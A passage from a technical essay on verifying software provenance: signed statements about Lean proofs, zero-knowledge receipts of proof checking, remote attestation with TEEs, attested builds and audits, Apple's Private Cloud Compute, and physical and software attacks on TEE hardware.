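Anyone can define a new type, as Legit Security points out, so a project could start signing statements about its proofs straight away. But other people's tools couldn't interpret the content until developers agreed on the fields.

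### The fields that a statement about `clamp` would need

Suppose a checking service has replayed a Lean proof that the compiled `clamp` meets its specification, and will now sign a statement about the result. The subject of the statement would be the binary, and all the other fields in this table would have to go into the content of the claim.

| Field | Entry for `clamp` | What can go wrong without it |
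|---|---|---|
| Binary | Digest of the compiled file | A supplier shows the statement beside a different file, such as the one with 4E in place of 4F |
| Source | Digest of the C code and build scripts | Someone who has reviewed the source can't tell whether it belongs to this binary |
| Specification | Digest of the theorem and every definition it uses | The theorem may guarantee only that the result lies between the limits |
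| Proof | Digest of the exported proof | Nobody can later repeat the same check |
| Machine model | Digest of the x86 semantics, with the processors it covers | The user runs the file on a processor that the theorem doesn't cover |
| Checker | Name, version and digest of each kernel | After a flaw, nobody can tell whether it affects this check |
| Axioms | The complete list | The proof may assume what it claims to prove |
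| Scope | Any code or proofs that the check left out | A build that skipped some proofs looks like a full check |
| Who and when | The service's identity and the date | The user may take the supplier's own check for an independent one |

If the theorem is about the C code, the statement must include the source digest and evidence about the compilation. That evidence could be the digest of a verified compiler with the options used, or the result of a translation validation on this binary.

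The service also has to protect its own signing identity. If it signs in the environment where it compiles the supplier's Lean project, code in a hostile project could steal the login token and use it to sign a statement about that project, much as the attackers did at TanStack. So the service should sign outside the sandbox where it builds the project.

### Who built it, whether the check ran, and whether the theorem is right

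A valid signature covers only what the signer examined, though users can easily assume it covers more. The build platform can report which source and tools it used for `clamp`, and a checking service can report that a kernel accepted a proof of a certain theorem. Neither report shows whether that theorem expresses what the user needs. The `clamp` that always returns lo satisfies its theorem, which covers only the result's range, so both signatures could be genuine and both statements accurate even though the program is useless.

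It would therefore help if each of these claims had its own statement, signed by whoever can vouch for it. The reviewer's statement would contain the digest of the specification, and a user could refuse the program unless the checking service's statement contained the same digest. The reviewer could still be wrong, but the user would at least know that someone other than the supplier had read the theorem.

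### Withdrawing statements after a checker flaw

Suppose the service signed its statement on 20 July 2026, naming the version of Lean that was current then. Eight days later, Lean's developers fixed a kernel flaw that let a forged proof pass. The signature on the statement is still valid, and nobody can delete its entry from the log. To restore confidence, someone has to take these steps:

1. Find every statement that names an affected version.
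2. Fetch each proof by its digest and replay it in the corrected checker.
3. Sign a new statement if the proof passes, or a withdrawal if it fails.

If people can search a log only by file or by signer, someone also has to index its statements by checker version for the first step. The search has to follow dependencies too. If a program's guarantee depends on a verified compiler, the program's statement may name a sound checker even though a faulty one checked the compiler's proof.

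Replaying the proofs is practical if someone has kept the exported copies. *Lean4Lean* (2026) describes a checker that can verify all of Mathlib and is 20% to 50% slower than Lean's official kernel, so running a second checker as well would roughly double the computation.

Users also have to learn about the withdrawal. An attacker who controls a user's connection could block the notice and keep showing the old statement. If statements expire after, say, three months, the user's software will eventually reject the old one even without the notice. The service then has to renew its statements regularly, and can replay the proofs in current checkers when it does.

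### A cryptographic proof that the checker accepted

With a signature, the user has to trust that the signer ran the checker. A zero-knowledge proof can remove this need, as it can for compilation. The virtual machine runs a proof checker instead of a compiler, and the user receives a receipt showing that a particular checker accepted a proof of a particular theorem. The supplier can keep the formal proof secret, which matters if it would reveal how a proprietary program works.

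Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built zkPi, the first system of this kind for Lean. With a limit of 4.5 minutes per theorem, it succeeded for 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library but only 14.1% of those in Mathlib. It translates the rules of Lean's logic directly into equations, but omits some of the rules. *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, applies the idea to the results of SMT solvers.

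To support all of Lean, *microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs an existing checker, nanoda, in a virtual machine called SP1. The receipt contains digests of the checker program and the exported proof, and an identifier for the theorem. If the theorem contains a program's bytes, as theorems about binaries do, the receipt is also tied to those bytes. The receipt doesn't list the axioms, so the user has to find out which ones the checker program permits.

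The computing resources required were measured for the theorem that n + m = m + n for all natural numbers. SP1 first produces a long receipt, and a further step can shorten it and hide the formal proof.

| | Ordinary check | Long receipt | Short receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to produce | none | 120 s | 957 s |
| Time to check | 2.6 ms | 135 ms | 276 ms |
| Size | 61 KB | 5.6 MB | 4 KB |

For such a small theorem, checking the short receipt takes about a hundred times as long as checking the proof itself. But the receipt's size and checking time were almost the same for all three theorems tested, so a receipt could save users a lot of work when the proof is large.

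The receipt is slow to produce. Generating the long receipt took about 46,000 times as long as the ordinary check. At that ratio, a proof that normally takes a minute to check would need about a month, although graphics processors would reduce this. Shortening the receipt added about 14 minutes here, and that time doesn't grow with the size of the proof.

*Ix* is meant to produce certificates of about 1 KB that take less than 100 milliseconds to check, whatever the size of the Lean program. It has a checker with its own correctness proof, derived from con-leche, but that proof doesn't cover the virtual machine. The developers warn against using Ix for any purpose yet.

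A receipt also can't make up for a bug in the checker. In spring 2026, Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had found an unusually efficient quantum circuit for breaking a common type of encryption, without revealing the circuit. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how its researcher exploited bugs in the program that measured the resources the circuit needed. Google's verifier accepted a forged proof that a circuit used none of the most resource-intensive operations, when it actually used almost six million. Google has since fixed the program, and the bugs don't affect its scientific claims.

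The virtual machine can have bugs too. LambdaClass's *The future of ZK is in RISC-V zkVMs* reports one in SP1 that let a malicious user prove false statements. If a supplier has kept the formal proof secret, only the supplier can recheck it after such a bug is found. For most programs, signed statements from several independent checking services are currently more practical, especially if the services publish the proofs.

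A user who relies on signed statements doesn't have to repeat the check, but has to trust the services that ran it, the security of those services' accounts and machines, and the signing service. With a receipt, the user doesn't have to trust whoever ran the checker, but has to trust the virtual machine and the cryptography. In both cases the checker must be sound, and someone has to judge whether the theorem is the right one. An untrusted author can still obtain genuine signatures for a valid proof of a weak theorem, or keep showing a withdrawn statement.

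## How can a user tell what a remote machine is running?

A signed statement about a proof identifies a binary by its digest, which anyone who has the file can recompute. But many programs run on other people's servers, where the user can't read the file. An operator could publish a proved binary with a genuine statement about it and then run something else. Remote attestation is meant to prevent this. The server's hardware signs a report containing the digest of the software it loaded, and the user checks the report before sending any data.

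### Measured boot and the signed report

A computer starts in stages. Built-in firmware loads a boot loader, which loads the operating system, which starts the program. In a measured boot, each stage computes the digest of the next one before handing over control, and adds it to a register that software can extend but never overwrite. If H is the digest function and the register starts at 0, it takes these values:

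- R₁ = H(0, H(boot loader))
- R₂ = H(R₁, H(operating system))
- R₃ = H(R₂, H(program))

Suppose an attacker installs an altered operating system that records the digest of the proved program but starts a different program. The boot loader adds the altered system's digest to the register before that system runs, so R₂ is already wrong. To hide this, the attacker would have to find another entry that returns R₃ to the expected value, which is infeasible.

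The register is often in a separate security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Similarly, a trusted execution environment (TEE) inside the processor computes a digest of the initial memory of one program or virtual machine, then isolates that memory from the rest of the computer. The user therefore doesn't have to trust the server's own operating system or its administrators.

A typical exchange has four steps:

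1. The user sends a fresh random number.
2. The remote program creates an encryption key and passes its public half to the hardware, along with the user's number.
3. The hardware signs the recorded digest, the number and the public key. The hardware's maker has certified the signing key.
4. The user checks the certificate, the signature and the number, compares the digest with an expected value, and encrypts the data with the program's public key.

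Without the fresh number, the operator could replay an old report from when the server ran the right program. The public key prevents the operator from passing on a report from a machine running the right program while a different machine receives the data.

Checking a file on one's own computer is much simpler, because it needs no signature, random number or certificate from a chip maker.

In both cases the user needs an expected value from a trustworthy source. If the operator supplies it, a match shows only that the operator is consistent. Lilly (2026) makes this point in *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE* about the Linux kernel that Meta runs in a TEE for WhatsApp. The reported digest is meaningful only if an outsider can rebuild the kernel from published source and get the same digest.

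### Changes after loading

The random number shows that the signature is new, but the digest may date from the last restart, perhaps months ago. If an attacker has since exploited a buffer overflow to insert code into the running program, the hardware still reports the same digest.

Linux can extend the record beyond start-up by logging the digest of each file as a program opens it. This catches a replaced library but not a change made directly in memory. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposal to detect cheating in online games, lists code injected into an already measured process among the attacks it can't detect.

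A proof can partly fill this gap. If a theorem about the binary rules out memory errors for every input, an attacker can't use such an error in that binary to insert code. The theorem doesn't cover the operating system, so an attacker could still break in through it unless it has proofs too.

### Ironclad Apps

In 2014, a team at Microsoft Research tried to prove all the software on the machine and then use attestation to show a remote user that this software was running. Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues (2014), in *Ironclad Apps*, describe a verified kernel, drivers, system libraries and cryptographic code, along with four applications:

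- a notary that gives documents a provable order in time,
- a password hasher, which makes a stolen password database much less useful to the thief,
- a counter that several users can rely on never to go backwards, and
- a database that answers questions about a group while limiting what the answers reveal about any one person.

The team wrote the specifications and code in Dafny. A compiler translated the code and its proof annotations into assembly, and a verifier then checked the assembly itself against the specification. A compiler bug could cause the verifier to reject the assembly, but a sound verifier wouldn't accept assembly that violated the specification.

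When an application starts, it generates a key pair, and the TPM signs the public key together with the digest of the loaded software. A user who knows the digest of the verified binary can then encrypt data so that only this program can read it. The theorem about the program also guarantees that a remote user sees the same replies the abstract specification would produce, so a bug can't leak another user's secrets through them.

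The work took just under three person-years, with nearly five lines of proof for each line of code. seL4 took far more effort, although the two systems are too different to compare strictly. The team did not prioritize speed, and some of the verified cryptography ran much more slowly than ordinary libraries. Users had to trust the verifier, its solver, the description of the hardware and the TPM. The team excluded physical attacks.

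No public service appears to offer this combination today. The whole-program proofs published in autumn 2026 cover more realistic software, but they haven't been connected to attestation.

### Attesting properties instead of digests

Ironclad's users could interpret the digest because they could examine the program and its proof. If the program is secret, a user who receives the expected digest from the developer can confirm that the server runs the developer's program, but not that the program has no backdoor.

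*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) traces work on this problem back to 2004, when Haldar and colleagues proposed a trusted virtual machine that would attest to how a program behaves. In the same year, Sadeghi and Stüble set out the general principle of property-based attestation, in which the remote machine shows that its software has a required property without revealing which software it is.

Such a scheme also handles updates better. Users who check digests have to learn a new one for each version of a program, while a property such as "never writes passwords to disk" can stay the same across versions.

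But someone still has to establish that each version has the property. In the early schemes, either a trusted certifier did this or whoever drew up a public list of acceptable configurations. Proof-carrying code needs no certifier, but the user must have the code to check the proof.

### Attested builders

A TEE can also vouch for work that it has finished. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, use one to record which source a binary came from:

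1. A server starts a fresh TEE from a public image that includes the compiler.
2. A small control program in the TEE opens a sandbox, which downloads the source and reports its digest.
3. The control program stores this digest and refuses any later one. Only then do the project's build scripts start.
4. When the build ends, the sandbox reports the digest of the binary.
5. The hardware signs the digests of the image, the source and the binary.

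The sandbox is necessary because build scripts can run any code. The TEE protects its contents from the server but doesn't protect one part of the contents from another, so without the sandbox a hostile script could replace the stored source digest.

An attested build would have exposed an attack like the one on SolarWinds in 2020. Attackers controlled that company's build server and replaced a source file during compilation, without changing the repository. In an attested build, they would have had to change either the image or the source, and the signed report contains the digest of each.

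Hugenroth and colleagues built eleven pieces of software, including the Linux kernel, the compiler Clang and five Debian packages that nobody had managed to build reproducibly. The total build time rose from 82 minutes to 94, or to 134 with a more strongly isolated sandbox. Starting the TEE took another 42 seconds per build. The method is fast enough for everyday use, unlike Ron and Monperrus's zero-knowledge proofs of compilation.

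The group also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on security protocols. Tamarin found attacks when the user skipped a check and none when the user performed every check. The model assumes that the TEE is sound, so it provides no evidence about the hardware.

Attested builds don't completely replace reproducible ones. The user has to know what is in the builder's image, and the best way to find out is to rebuild it. *Kettle* (2026), a later system of this type, therefore makes its own releases reproducible. Hugenroth and colleagues also suggest running one reproducible build in TEEs from several makers. If all the results match, the user needs only one of the makers to be honest, without having to know which.

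### Attestable Audit

Imamura adds a second program, the auditor, which examines the source inside a TEE. The developer gives the secret source to both the builder and the auditor, deploys the binary, and sends the user the signed reports from both programs. The user then asks the running server for a third report.

| Signed report | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Builder | Digests of the source, the build settings and the binary |
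| Auditor | Digests of the source, the build settings and any secret extra input; the audit's public settings; the verdict |
| Running server | Digest of the loaded program and the user's fresh number |

Suppose a company keeps the source of `clamp` secret. The user first recomputes the digests of the builder and the auditor from public releases to check that both are the published versions. The user then checks that both reports contain the same source digest and build settings, and that the server has loaded the binary identified in the builder's report. If everything matches, the user can conclude, without seeing the source or the binary, that the running program came from source that received the stated verdict.

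The first two reports need no random number because they record finished work, so one audit can cover any number of servers. However, a digest hides a file only if nobody can guess the file's contents. `clamp` is so short that a competitor could guess its contents by compiling a few likely versions and comparing the digests.

Imamura's prototype covers only a small part of this design. It runs inside SGX, Intel's older type of TEE. It takes a Python script, checks its syntax and scans it with Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes, then produces a valid signed report with the verdict and the script's digest. The prototype has no attested builder and doesn't implement the user's side of the protocol. Imamura argues that running an audit in a TEE should add only a constant-factor overhead, but gives no measurements. The paper therefore shows that such a certificate can be produced,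 but provides little evidence of how the whole system would perform.

The design explicitly allows the auditor to be a proof checker. The theorem and its assumptions would be part of the public settings, and the formal proof would be the secret extra input. A proof checker suits the role better than most tools because an accepted proof establishes a definite theorem, whereas a program may still have problems when Bandit reports none. Imamura warns that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. This is a weakness with fuzzing, but a valid proof is still valid however many earlier attempts failed.

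Nobody appears to have built such an auditor. The specification must be public so that users can read and judge the theorem, but the program it refers to is secret. The auditor itself would have to insert the program into the public specification, because a theorem supplied by the developer could be about a different program. The auditor should also accept only an exported proof, so that it never runs the developer's code.

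If the theorem is about source code, the compiler in the attested builder must translate that code correctly. A theorem about the binary removes this requirement. The auditor could then compute the binary's digest directly, so the system wouldn't need a builder.

*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) presents a similar system for secret software, AI models and data. The system can also certify facts that nobody could reproduce later, such as where a computation ran or how much energy it used.

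### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation in a consumer product. When an AI request is too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac, the device sends it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple introduced in 2024. The servers have to read the request to answer it, so Apple needed a way to assure users that nobody else would read it.

According to *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple publishes the digests of all the software on these servers in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested digests match a release in the log can read it. The user doesn't have to do anything, which is a large advantage over schemes that depend on people comparing digests.

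The design also guards against changes after loading. A server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine, and the list of approved code can't change while the server is running. The servers have no remote shell or debugging tools. Apple also limits the damage from a single compromised machine. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, and only a few servers can read each request, so an attacker can't easily steer a chosen person's requests to a machine they control.

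Outsiders can inspect the software, but Apple publishes no proof that the software handles requests correctly. Apple promises to release the binaries within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if a newer version replaces them. A device may therefore trust a release for weeks before any outsider can examine it. Researchers get the complete binaries but only part of the source. In October 2024, AppleInsider reported that the released source included the code that creates and checks the attestations.

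A malicious release would leave permanent evidence in the log, which is a strong deterrent for a company with Apple's reputation. The log gives less protection against an honest mistake that inspectors overlook. Apple uses proofs elsewhere. In May 2026, it published an article on formally verifying its cryptographic library, corecrypto.

On 8 June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run in Google's data centres. Apple Must's *Apple confirms Private Cloud Compute now works on Google’s cloud* quotes Apple's head of security engineering, who said that the requirements are the same but the hardware is different. These servers use Intel processors with TDX, Intel's TEE for virtual machines, NVIDIA's confidential-computing GPUs and a Google security chip. InfoQ (2026) described the rollout in July as a preview, with Apple's own servers still in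 use and an updated security guide due later in the year.

### Attacks on the hardware

TDX was among the technologies that researchers had defeated the previous autumn. In 2025, several groups showed that someone with physical access to a server can attach a device between the processor and its memory and extract secrets from a TEE. In one of these attacks, TEE.fail, the secrets included the keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can produce a valid report for software that isn't running. According to Imamura, the equipment for the attack cost less than $1,000.

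Sakurai explains in *TEE Anchor* (2026) that current TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always looks the same from outside. Changing this requires new processors, which Sakurai doesn't consider realistic for 2026.

AMD and Intel don't plan to fix the weakness that TEE.fail exploits in existing products. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope for its TEE and that it will provide no mitigation. Intel still considers attacks of this type out of scope, according to its *TEE.fail* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside research.

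These replies are consistent with the makers' earlier documents, but they undermine a common reason for using attestation. Users want it because they don't trust the operator, who has physical access to the machine. Hugenroth and colleagues expected chip makers to repair most flaws quickly through firmware updates, after which developers could rebuild the affected binaries, but that doesn't work for a flaw the makers have decided not to fix.

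For now, the practical defence is to establish who controls the building that houses the machine. Sakurai proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages. The user then compares this identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. The comparison took about five milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware. It prevents an attacker who tampers with their own server from passing it off as one in a guarded data centre. Intel offers a similar scheme, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. Neither scheme protects the user if the organisation is dishonest. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral party host the builder and auditor, since a developer who ran them at home could forge both reports.

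Guards and locked doors also don't stop software attacks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that obtained the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors derives its attestation keys. When such a secret leaks, the manufacturer has to revoke the affected keys or firmware versions, and developers have to repeat their attested builds and audits on secure machines. If the build is reproducible, the binary stays the same and only the certificate needs replacing.

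A user can check which software a server loaded, without relying on the operator's word, by comparing a fresh attestation report with a digest from a reproducible build. The user still has to trust the maker of the hardware and its signing keys, the people with physical access to the machine, and any unproved software that could change the program after loading. If the program is secret, the user also has to trust the attested builder and auditor, including the compiler inside them. An untrusted author could still obtain a genuine certificate for a weak property, and an untrusted operator who extracts a signing key could forge the report.
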